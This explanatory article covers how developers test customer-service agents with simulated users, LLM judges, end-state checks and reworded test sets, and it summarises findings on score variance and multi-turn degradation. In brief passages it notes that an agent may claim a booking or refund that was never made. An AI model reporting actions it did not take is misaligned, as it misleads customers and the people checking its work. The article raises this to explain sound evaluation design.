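# Testing a language model with another: simulated users, LLM judges and fixed test sets

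## Why one language model is used to test another

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Many companies now use one to talk to customers and connect it to their own systems so that it can look up an order or issue a refund. Developers call a model that can take such actions an agent. They need to test how well it serves users before release and after every change. The older method is a fixed test set, a stored list of inputs, usually with correct answers, that stays the same for every model and every run. A newer method uses language models in two other roles. A simulated user plays the person talking to the agent, and an LLM (large language model) judge follows instructions to grade what the agent produced. The tested model is the model or agent being measured. One underlying model can fill all three roles under different instructions.

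*State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found that customer service was the most common main use of agents. An online shoe shop, for example, might have a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, and a policy that customers may return shoes within 30 days of delivery. Three customers write in wanting a refund for shoes that arrived twelve days ago and are too small. The first asks for the refund in two polite sentences that include the order number, the delivery date and the reason. The second writes "the shoes dont fit what do i do". The third is furious and gets the order number wrong.

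All three conversations should end with one refund on the right order, but the agent has to do different work in each. For the first customer, it can check the date and act. It has to ask the second customer which order this is, and whether a refund or another size would help. The third customer's number may belong to a stranger's order, so the agent has to notice the mismatch and get the correct number from someone who doesn't want to look for it. A fixed test set that contains the request once, clearly worded, covers only the first customer. The developer could add wording variants, which are rewritten inputs meant to ask for the same thing, but a new opening line still leaves out everything the customer says afterwards.

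### Three sources of variation

Suppose the agent passes 80% of its test conversations on Monday and 74% on Tuesday, though nobody has changed it. The score may have dropped because the users phrased their requests differently, the agent answered the same message differently, or the judge graded the same answer differently.

Developers want simulated users to vary, as real customers do, but the agent's responses also vary because language models choose each next word partly at random. Given the same message from the furious customer twice, the agent can ask for the correct number the first time and refund a stranger's order the second. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the variation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group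 of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests together. In creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10 to 34% of the variance, depending on the measure, came from running one model repeatedly on one prompt. A developer who runs each prompt only once can easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the prompt.

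Judges vary for the same reason, and the wording of their instructions adds to the variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions worded differently, and agreement fell on all four tasks. The drop remained after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the variation was concentrated in items that were already borderline. A judge therefore has to be defined as a particular model with a particular set of instructions.

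Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured how much scores vary between fresh responses to the same questions and between repeated gradings of the same responses. They put questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to three commercial chat products, collected three responses to each question, and had the same panel of three judges grade every response three times. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points between responses and 0.15 between gradings. The other two products also varied more between responses than between gradings. Both kinds of variation are small partly because each score averages over 5,414 narrow claims, and the judges only had to decide whether an answer contained each claim. A shop with fifty test conversations and a loose criterion such as "was the agent helpful?" should expect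 much more variation from both sources.

Keeping the same panel throughout also hides something. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, looked at what happens when the judge itself changes, and modelled each score as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the tested model's average score over a panel of judges, α is the effect of the particular scenario, β is the chance variation in the particular answer, γ is how much more lenient or strict this judge is than the panel, and ε is the remainder. Five models answered the 80 questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, and the same five graded all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance between judges was 0.339 and the variance between repeated answers was 0.076. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. This fits with the Microsoft result. Asking the same judges again changes little, but swapping one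 judge for another can shift every score in the same direction, and averaging over more conversations doesn't remove that shift.

A simulated user makes it harder to tell why an agent's results vary, because the user's wording also changes from run to run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests retail and airline support agents. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about a quarter of them eight times out of eight. The simulated customer received the same instructions each time. Some of the failures presumably came from the customer's awkward wording and some from the agent's inconsistency, but the two figures don't show how many came from each. A developer who needs to know has to hold one part fixed at a time. A different verdict on a second grading of a stored transcript comes from the judge, and a different answer on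 a second run from a stored message comes from the tested model.

### Varying the inputs and grading the outputs

People often group simulated users and LLM judges under a phrase like "using AI to test AI", and then expect one to do the other's job. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to grade, C is its context (such as the customer's question and the return policy) and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a rating, or a preference between two answers. This function doesn't generate new customers. If the shoe shop adds a judge to its fixed test set, it can grade the agent's replies to the first customer more flexibly, but it learns nothing about how the agent would handle the other two.

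A simulated user alone leaves the opposite gap. It can play a vague or furious customer in fifty conversations, but it doesn't grade them. In *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants*, Richards and Wessel (2025) compared the two methods for programming assistants. They found simulated users useful for exploring realistic conversations but questioned whether they could supply reliable numbers. They considered LLM judges good for numbers but not for exploring conversations, so they proposed using both.

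A test can use a simulated user without an LLM judge, or a judge without a simulated user. MT-Bench has a judge and a stored list of questions. τ-bench has a simulated user and, instead of a judge, an end-state check, which is a rule-based test of what the agent did. A program compares the shop's database after the conversation with the one correct final database, and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one of these requests is possible, will accept whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the only change it makes to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The simulated user and the agent can otherwise phrase the conversation however they like. Each task needs careful preparation because it must allow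 exactly one correct outcome.

A simulated user also becomes a judge when a developer asks it to rate the conversation it has just had. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls the first role "interactor" and the second "evaluator", and tests the evaluator role separately against real people. Testing it separately seems right, because a model can play an angry customer convincingly and still be a poor grader.

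### Why the grader is a language model

Testing with varied inputs requires a flexible grader. A developer can store the predictable good answer to a tidy request, but not the answer to a furious customer's fourth message, because that depends on what the agent wrote in its third.

Rules are still the best way to check outcomes recorded in a database. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists, and advises developers to prefer rule-based graders where they can. In its example of a refund for a frustrated customer, rules check that the refund went through and the ticket is closed, while a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. Yao and colleagues concede that even in τ-bench, an agent can leave the database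 correct while breaking the shop's policy, by issuing a return the customer never confirmed.

Simple text comparison cannot fill this gap. Exact matching works for an order number but fails when the agent gives the right answer in different words. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation long relied on scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a stored reference. Richards and Wessel give an example about sorting a list in Python. The reference recommends one command for making a sorted copy and another for sorting the original. An answer that wrongly swaps the two commands scores 0.80 on BLEU because nearly all the words match, while a correct answer in fresh wording scores 0.28. In the shoe shop, the wrong reply "you can return them within 90 days" differs from the correct one by a single number.

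People grade free text far better than a check against stored answers does, but a developer who runs each of 200 scenarios five times has 1,000 transcripts to read after every change to the agent's instructions. The developer could instead script the customer's messages in advance, so that the agent's replies stay predictable enough to check against stored answers. Melnyk and Sangameswaran (2025), in *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation*, a notice about Google's toolkit for building agents, describe such scripts as brittle because a slight change in the agent's behaviour breaks them. For example, if the script has the customer give the order number in the second message but the agent first asks for an email address, the scripted reply doesn't answer the agent's question. Google replaces the script with a simulated user that starts with a fixed opening message and then improvises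 from a plan written in plain language.

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Others were already trying the idea, but nobody had studied it systematically. They had noticed that people clearly preferred models trained on conversations, while standard tests showed little difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B, a version of it trained on conversations, scored 52.1. When GPT-4 graded their answers to the open questions of MT-Bench out of ten, the scores were 2.61 and 6.39. To find out whether such grades could be trusted, the researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.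 With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The study also found several biases in the judges, which later work has studied at length.

LLM judges have since become common, but people still check outputs too. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of 31 deployed agents relied on human checking, 52% on an LLM judge and 42% on rules, with some using more than one method. Every team interviewed that used a judge also had people review some of its output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves judges for items that a program cannot verify, and asks evaluators to check the judges against a human-labelled sample, a set of answers or conversations that both people and the judge have graded.

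### The procedure from scenario to score

With both models in place, a test of the shoe shop's agent runs as follows.

1. The developer writes a scenario: the goal, facts and constraints that the simulated user receives before the conversation. For the third customer it might specify shoes delivered twelve days ago, a wish for a refund, a bad temper, and an order number with two digits swapped, which the customer corrects only when the agent points out the mismatch. The agent sees none of this. A careless scenario can leave two outcomes equally defensible, so that the agent fails for picking the one the developer did not have in mind.

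2. The simulated user opens the conversation and replies to each of the agent's messages until it reaches its goal, gives up or hits a limit on the number of turns. It may turn out more patient than any real customer, or volunteer the correct order number before the agent has asked.

3. The tested model answers, looks up orders and issues refunds in a test copy of the shop's systems. If that copy has different tools or an outdated return policy, the result describes an agent that no customer will ever meet.

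4. The test software saves a transcript of every message, every action the agent took and every result that came back. A transcript that leaves out the actions can show a courteous promise of a refund and conceal that none followed.

5. A judge grades the transcript, an end-state check examines the final database, or the developer uses both. The judge may pass a fluent answer that misstates the 30-day rule, while the end-state check will pass an agent that refunded the right order and insulted the customer on the way.

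6. The developer combines the verdicts, over many scenarios and several runs of each, into an overall score. An agent that nearly always helps the first customer and hardly ever the third can still end up with a respectable average.

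## Rewording the questions in a fixed test set

The easiest way to vary the inputs is to have a language model reword each question in the fixed test set several times. The stored answer stays the same, and the tested model answers every version. Suppose the shoe shop stores the question "My shoes arrived twelve days ago and they're too small. Can I get a refund?" with the answer "yes, within 30 days of delivery". A reworded version might be "I'd like my money back for a pair delivered twelve days ago, since they turned out too small. Is that possible?" The answer is still yes, so the developer gets a second test item without writing a second answer.

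In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the writing model, GPT-4.1-mini, a cue for each reworded version of a question to keep the versions from being nearly identical. Some cues asked for changes in structure, such as reordering clauses or swapping in synonyms, and others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. A program then discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original.

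The researchers then used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each version still asked for exactly the same thing. They also ran a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, and kept a version only if the implication held in both directions. Testing both directions catches dropped facts. "My shoes arrived twelve days ago and are too small" implies "my shoes are too small", but the reverse doesn't hold, and without the delivery date the refund question has no definite answer. Five people then reviewed 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic decision on 97 to 98% of them.

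The tested model answers all the remaining versions under the same settings. One scorer grades every answer, and its instructions must also stay fixed, because rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. The last step is to combine the several results for each question into a score.

### Five summaries of the same results

Let y(i,j) be 1 if the tested model answers wording j of question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. With n questions and m wordings of each, the share of wordings it gets right on question i is

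A(i) = (1/m) Σⱼ y(i,j)

Faghih and colleagues call this the question's accessibility. Developers can then summarise the whole test in several ways:

- Average over wordings: (1/n) Σᵢ A(i)
- Worst wording: the lowest value, over j, of (1/n) Σᵢ y(i,j)
- Best wording: the highest value, over j, of the same quantity
- Right in every wording: the share of questions with A(i) = 1
- Right in at least one wording: the share of questions with A(i) > 0

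The worst and best wordings are meaningful only if wording j is the same kind of rewrite for every question, such as "the casual version" or "the version with numbered options". If a model paraphrased each question freely, the third version of one question has nothing in common with the third version of another. "Worst case" then has to mean the worst wording of each question separately, and the worst-case score is the share of questions answered correctly in every wording.

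Suppose two models answer 10 questions, each asked in 5 wordings. Model A fails two questions in all five wordings and gets everything else right. Model B fails exactly one wording of every question. Both get 40 of 50 answers right, an average of 80%. But if a question counts only when the model gets every wording right, Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 0%. If one correct wording is enough, Model A still scores 80% and Model B scores 100%.

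These failures need different fixes. The developer can look up the two questions Model A fails and may find that both concern exchanges, which the agent's instructions never mention. Model B's failures aren't concentrated in one topic. If it always fails the casual version, its worst-wording score is 0%, which points the developer to that wording. But if the failures are spread evenly across the five versions, every wording scores 80%, and the developer can see the problem only by comparing the results for each question across its wordings.

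Which model is better depends on what happens after a wrong answer. If a customer phrases a request in k independent ways, the chance that at least one succeeds is the average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, where A is the chance of success on a given question. The chance that all succeed is the average of Aᵏ. With two attempts, Model B succeeds at least once 96% of the time and both times 64% of the time, while Model A's figure is 80% for both. Model B is better if customers can spot a bad answer and ask again, and Model A is better if the agent issues refunds that nobody checks.

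By the same formulas, the every-wording score falls as the developer adds wordings. A model that handles 80% of all possible wordings of each question will get all of two random wordings right 64% of the time, all of five 33% of the time, and all of ten 11% of the time. Scores from tests with different numbers of wordings therefore aren't comparable. To compare models, Faghih and colleagues also estimate the chance of getting all of five random wordings right, however many they ran. If the model got c of m wordings right, that chance is C(c,5)/C(m,5), where C(c,5) is the number of ways to choose five items from c. For a model that got nine out of ten right, the chance is 126/252, or 50%.

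### Effects on scores and rankings

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, made five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and ran 34 models on them. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by picking a random wording for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the mixed versions, five did about the same and one did worse. The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

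A model that gives the same answer however a question is worded isn't necessarily accurate. Among the models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate. Four of the weakest had identical scores on all six benchmarks, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they were probably choosing the same option number whatever the question. Among the larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together.

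*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group that wrote the accessibility study, is a better source for the size of the drop. It covers 13 models on four benchmarks with free-form answers. Averaging over the paraphrases usually changed a score by less than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions changed much more. The researchers compared each question's original result with its most common result across wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 23% of the questions changed result, but the overall score stayed exactly the same because gains and losses cancelled out.

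Some of those changes involve a third label besides right and wrong, "not attempted", which the scorers on the two factual benchmarks used when a model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the same small Qwen model got only about 1% of the original questions right, yet rewording changed its result on 22%. Nearly all of those changes must be between a wrong answer and no answer. The paper's headline figures for weak models therefore exaggerate how often wording decides whether a user gets a correct answer.

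The later accessibility study counts only success and failure. It is larger, with 18 to 21 models per benchmark and typically 7 to 10 wordings per question. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4-Mini, a small model from 2026. The table gives the median over models. The "Every wording" column covers all the wordings tested, and because their number differs between benchmarks, its rows aren't strictly comparable.

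| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (choosing the right tool call) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

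The BFCL row matters most to the shoe shop, because an agent that looks up orders has to turn a customer's sentence into the right tool call. A typical model scored 74% on the original requests, but it got only 58% of them right in every wording.

As in Lunardi and colleagues' results, ranking the models by their average over wordings gave almost the same order as ranking them by the original questions, with τ between 0.90 and 0.99. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose averages differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model more often got all five wordings of a question right, while the other more often got at least one right. Much of this follows from arithmetic. With two wordings, the chance of getting both right and the chance of getting at least one right always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, a lead on one measure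 means an equal deficit on the other. Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, but they can be large. On MMLU, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but the older version was 10.0 points ahead on getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points behind on getting at least one right.

A developer who retests after every change has more reason to worry, because a change that looks like an improvement on the original questions can make the model less reliable when they are reworded. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its MMLU score by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it got right in every wording by 4.4 points.

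Some of this variation could come from the ordinary randomness of language models. To check, the researchers gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Running one wording five times therefore makes a model look more dependable than it will be for customers who phrase the same request differently.

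Models may also do better on the original wording because they saw the questions in training. Lunardi and colleagues noticed that rewording hurt more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the trend across six benchmarks wasn't statistically significant. Memorisation also can't explain why rewording sometimes helps. In the accessibility study, the median model correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the GSM8K questions it had failed in their original form.

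### When the grading makes the difference

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates. The templates changed only the text around the questions, such as the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the instructions for presenting the answer. With the traditional method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When an LLM judge read the model's answers and compared them with the stored correct answer, the standard deviation across templates dropped from 28 points to half a point.

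The model had mostly been giving the right answer in a form the scoring method missed. Rankings also became more consistent across templates for the four models that the researchers could grade both ways. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on that test, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions. A language model isn't always necessary, since on maths problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

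This is a good reason to distrust older reports of huge swings, but not to dismiss the rest of the evidence. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. The paper presents this as evidence of stability, but the verdict changed at least once on the remaining 27%, including nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions. The papers on each side disagree less than their titles suggest, since average scores hold fairly steady under competent grading even though results on individual questions are less stable.

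### How many wordings a test needs

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat this as a sampling problem. All the acceptable ways of presenting a test form a very large pool, and the developer can afford to run only a few. A sample of n is big enough if

P( |estimate from n − true value| > ε ) < δ

and they suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, meaning that the estimate should be within one point at least 90% of the time. The condition applies both to the average score and to its variance.

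Since nobody can run the whole pool, they run one model on 100 random presentations and treat the result as the truth. They then draw many smaller subsets, measure how far each subset's result is from that one, and pick the smallest size that meets the condition. That size depends on both the model and the benchmark, but a smaller model can be used to estimate it for a larger one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters needed at least as many presentations as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so a developer who adopts the smaller model's number will run enough for the larger one.

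Other results give a rough idea of the scale. On the science test, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same spread and ranking stability from 12 templates as from more than 100. For a plain average, even fewer will do, because additional questions help more than additional wordings. If V is the variance between questions and W the variance between wordings of one question, the variance of the average is

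(V + W/m) / n

Doubling the number of questions n halves the whole expression, while doubling the number of wordings m halves only the second part. For a fixed number of model calls, the average is therefore most precise when each call uses a different question. But the developer needs at least two wordings of a question to learn how consistently the model answers it.

Faghih and colleagues tried that compromise, running two random wordings of a random half of the questions, which requires as many answers as an ordinary run. On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, the results were reliably within five points of the full result for every model, both for the average score and for the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings. On MATH-500, where half the test was 53 questions, the average was reliably that close for only 29% of the models. A shop with fifty stored questions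 has a similarly small test. It can run ten or twelve wordings of each question and probably should, but if the fifty questions are a poor sample of what customers ask, rewording them won't fix that.

### Typos, capitals and tone

The rewordings described so far are all fluent English, sometimes because the filters reject anything else. If the only change to a twenty-word message is two misspelt words, it still shares 90% of its words with the original, so the 80% rule above would reject it as a near-copy. Messages like the one from the shoe shop's second customer have to be produced differently. A program can add typos, remove punctuation or switch everything to lower case, but slang and emotional tone need a person or a language model.

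Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind on medical questions. They changed details that shouldn't affect the medical advice in 61 cancer-patient messages written by GPT-4 and 147 real posts from a health forum. A program inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. A language model made the tone uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic), or swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models answered each version three times. One of the four, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

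The models sometimes changed their advice even when the message was identical, so the researchers subtracted that rate. After the subtraction, typos changed the advice about managing at home in 7.0% of cases, lower case in 6.0%, an uncertain tone in 9.8% and a colorful tone in 12.9%. The changes also tended towards less care. Averaged over all nine kinds of edit, the rate at which models told patients to look after themselves when clinicians had said they needed more care rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy didn't change, presumably because mistakes in the other direction became rarer. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it hides the increase in the kind that is worse for patients.

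In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 written cases, some of them through a simulated conversation with a patient. Typos did lower accuracy here, by 6.5 to 7.5 points depending on how the case was presented.

The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for typos. The colorful versions were longer than the originals, by 17 words on average for the cancer messages, and the added words may have carried information. A hesitant description of a symptom can also be a clue that a doctor might reasonably respond to. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the treatment decisions of clinicians and models on the same altered cases, so changes in a model's decisions can be compared with changes in the clinicians' decisions. The four models that Gourabathina and colleagues used were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med,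 all well behind current systems. Later models may react less to the edits. The design is easy to adapt to the shoe shop, since a developer can apply the same edits to stored questions and check whether the agent still grants the refund.

Even a typo can change the correct answer to a question. If the program swaps two digits of an order number, the message refers to a different order, and the stored answer no longer applies.

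### Where rewording stops working

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) had models write nine variations of each trivia question and found that they occasionally changed the meaning despite explicit instructions to preserve it. Even a small error rate can affect many questions when the score requires a correct answer to every wording. Suppose 2.5% of the accepted versions ask for something slightly different, which is about the rate at which people and the automatic check disagreed in the accessibility study. With eight wordings per question and independent errors, 18% of the questions would have at least one faulty version. Many faulty versions would do no harm, and some of the disagreements surely arose because the checker was too strict. Still, 18% is uncomfortably close to the 20% of GSM8K questions on which a typical model's result depended on the wording.

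A stricter check in *Same Question, Different Answers* supports the suspicion for strong models. In that earlier study, GPT-4.1-mini had both written the reworded questions and checked them. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to agree that the meaning was unchanged, the share of GSM8K questions with a changed result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weaker Llama 3 8B, it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. These results confirm the researchers' overall pattern, as they say, but a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in the better models disappeared with better paraphrases. A developer testing a strong model should therefore read the wordings it failed on before concluding that the model is at fault.

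Fluent rewordings leave out much of what real users do, so both papers from the group call their estimates lower bounds. Both papers also give every wording equal weight, although a real shop might get a hundred messages like "refund pls" for each complete, courteous paragraph. A developer with access to past messages could weight each wording by how often customers write that way.

This method cannot cover the second customer's vague message. The message leaves out facts that the stored answer depends on, so a working meaning check would reject it. If the developer added it to the test set anyway, the agent would ask which order the customer meant, and the test would end because nobody could reply.

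## How a simulated user is built

A simulated user can supply the missing replies. Before each turn, a program gives a language model the scenario and everything that the customer and the agent have written so far, and the model writes the customer's next message. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, express this as

uₜ ~ P(u | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ)

Here Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, Ψ is what the developer has told the model about the person it plays, and uₜ is the next message, which the model draws at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Any difference between the furious customer and the polite one has to come from Ψ or from the model's training.

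### A customer in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and an invented airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. They wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. The shop's agent has a written policy, seven tools that change the database and eight that don't, most of which look things up. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's account, but the agent has to apply the others itself. When the researchers took the policy away, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 4.4 points in the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, and by 22.4 points at the airline, where the baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class.

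In the water-bottle task, the scenario gives the simulated customer a name (Mei Davis), a postcode and a mood ("in debt and sad today, but very brief"). Mei's instructions are to raise the return and the exchange together and find out how much money each would save. The scenario leaves out the shop's rule allowing only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to learn it from the agent.

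The model playing Mei, an early version of GPT-4, received the agent's messages but not its tool calls. If the agent said it had processed a return when it hadn't, the simulated customer had no way to tell, just as a real customer wouldn't know until the refund failed to arrive. The researchers set the customer's temperature to 1, which varied its wording from run to run, and the agent's to 0, which kept its randomness low. When Mei had nothing more to ask, the model wrote a stop marker, and the end-state check ran. The test also stopped after 30 agent actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

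The model playing the customer has the whole scenario from the start, and only its instructions keep it from putting everything into the first message. It can also make up a fact that the scenario doesn't contain. If the scenario doesn't name a payment method and the agent asks for one, the customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. The two runs then leave the database in different states, and at least one of them fails through no fault of the agent.

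To catch such gaps, the researchers ran a first version of each scenario with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and reworded the scenario until they found no ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and reread those the agent rarely or never solved. Even then, four of GPT-4o's 40 failures in one run of the 115 shop tasks came from a typo or ambiguity in the scenario. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on τ-bench, notes that some tasks are still unsolvable or have more than one defensible outcome, despite later revisions.

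The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In one task, the customer wanted a particular kind of lamp but approved the one the agent recommended without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers do this too and that a good agent should cope. That is a reasonable standard for agents, but the end-state check assumes that the customer sticks to the scenario, so a good agent can fail because the customer forgot part of it.

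Newer designs let the simulated customer do more than write messages. τ-bench now includes a phone company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through using those tools, as in real technical support. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer that can also use a website. Its scenario contains a profile of the person, a goal, and the knowledge the person could have, such as the shop's help pages. At each step, the program captures the current web page, and the model either calls a tool or acts on the page by clicking or typing. This repeats until the model ends the session or reaches a limit on turns. In the shoe shop, the scenario for such a customer wouldn't need to include the order number. When the agent asked for it, the customer could look it up on the order page, and might copy the wrong one.

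### Revealing a question one fact at a time

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and many developers already have a fixed test set. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) turned the questions in such test sets into conversations while keeping the stored answers. One of their examples is a school maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? The answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12.

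A language model split the question into pieces, and the researchers checked the result. The first piece always states the general aim, in this case to find how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Each of the others adds one fact: his opponent is his sister, he can make 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the tested model's last reply, and reworded it to sound natural, but it could reveal no more than one per turn. Whenever the tested model offered an answer, the program scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or when no pieces were left.

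A tested model given only the rate and the target may answer "three hours". When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer and start again. The researchers ran 600 questions of six kinds on 15 models, ten times each. In May 2025, they reported that scores were 39% lower on average when the questions came in pieces than when the same models got the whole question at once. The rewording explains little of the drop, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces together as a bulleted list.

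The models kept most of their ability. For each question, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores on the good runs fell 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Judging from the transcripts, this probably happened because models answered too early, filled in missing facts with guesses, and later relied on their own wrong answers. On four of the six kinds of task, repeating the earlier facts in every user message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it was given the complete question.

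A faulty simulated user could cause part of such a drop. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. They think the true drop with real people is larger, because their simulated user never strays from the topic and always supplies every fact in the end. However, the pace of the conversations could exaggerate the drop, since few real customers would spread a snowball problem over five messages. The pace may not matter much, though, because in a smaller experiment with 31 questions and two versions of GPT-4o, splitting a question into just two pieces made the models unreliable.

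Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a new average drop of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. In September 2026, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of split questions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses are in points rather than percentages of the original score, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%.

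Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the problem. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. They rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required the right tool calls but fell by 13.3 on programming tasks, presumably because an early draft of a program is worth keeping. The work of an agent that looks up orders is more like the tool-call tasks than the programming tasks.

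All these users add facts but never change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, wrote conversations in which users do change their minds, by working backwards from a stored question. By the last turn, the user's request always matches the original question exactly, so the stored answer still applies. A language model invents the earlier turns, in which the user might give a different value and later correct it, or start with a related task that leads up to the final one. A shoe shop could build a conversation in which the customer asks about exchanging the shoes, gives the wrong order number, corrects it, and finally makes the refund request stored in the test set.

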